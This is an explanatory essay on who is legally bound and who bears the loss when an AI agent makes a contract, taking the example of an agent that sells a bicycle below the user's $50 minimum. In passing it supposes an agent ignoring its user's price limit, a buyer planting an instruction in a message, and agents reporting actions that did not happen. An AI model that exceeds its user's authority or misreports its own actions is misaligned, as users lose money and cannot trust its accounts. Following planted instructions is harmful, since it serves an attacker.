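The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) dates from 1999, and every US state except New York has adopted it. It defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or read the terms. A program can also form a contract with a person. Under the official comments, the program is a tool, and the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results. The comments also recognize that programs might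 one day act autonomously, and leave courts to adapt the law if they do.

In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, which has legal force only where a state enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. However, the other party to the contract may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

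In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. The chatbot told a man whose grandmother had died that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, but the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the man about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is consistent with UETA's treatment of software as a tool.

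Since 1 January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that it did not cause the harm. In the Perplexity case, also in 2026, the appeals court was deciding a question about computer access, but it treated the agent as something its user operates. In February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, began an initiative on AI agents that prioritises their identity, authorisation and security, according to Shapira and colleagues. Such standards could help establish who authorised a deal, but not who pays if it goes badly.

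### If the agent sells the bicycle for $40

Suppose the user advertises a used bicycle at $80 and sets a minimum of $50, but the agent accepts $40 from a buyer who did nothing wrong. Under UETA, the sale probably binds the user, because they chose to sell through the agent and the buyer had no way to know about the limit. The price is also low but not absurd. If it were $4, the buyer should have suspected a mistake, and a court would be more likely to let the user cancel.

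UETA's rule on errors would not help the seller here. It lets a person undo their own mistake when dealing with someone else's software, if the software gave them no chance to correct it. A buyer who typed $600 instead of $60 might use the rule, but the seller's problem is a mistake by software they chose themselves.

The user loses $10, because a repair shop would have paid $50. Who bears that loss depends mostly on what went wrong.

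| Why the agent accepted $40 | Does the sale bind the user? | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The user entered the wrong limit | Yes, probably | The user |
| The model ignored the limit and nothing checked the price | Yes, probably | The user, unless their contract with the deployer or consumer law says otherwise |
| The deployer had promised a hard limit, which failed | Yes, probably | The user at first, with a reasonable claim against the deployer |
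| The buyer knew the user had not authorised a price below $50 | Probably not | Nobody, if the user still has the bicycle |
| The buyer planted an instruction in a message | Probably not, because of the fraud | The buyer, if the user can find them and prove it |

In *Moffatt*, Air Canada had to pay because its own chatbot misled its customer. In the bicycle sale, the agent was acting for the user, so the user is in the airline's position towards the buyer. *Moffatt* therefore does not give the user a claim against the deployer. Recovering the $10 from the deployer is a separate dispute, which depends on what the deployer promised and whether its terms of service validly limit what it owes. A claim against the provider is more remote if the user has no contract with it.

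Product liability law is unlikely to help either. The European Union's new rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. People can use them to claim compensation for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for a bad price.

The user would need records to support any of these claims. A signed mandate could prove that they set the limit at $50, and a log of tool calls could show whether the software checked it. The agent's account would be weaker evidence, since agents sometimes report things that did not happen. Few people would go to court over $10, so the user's best option is probably to write to the buyer at once, explain the mistake and ask to cancel the sale before the buyer collects the bicycle.
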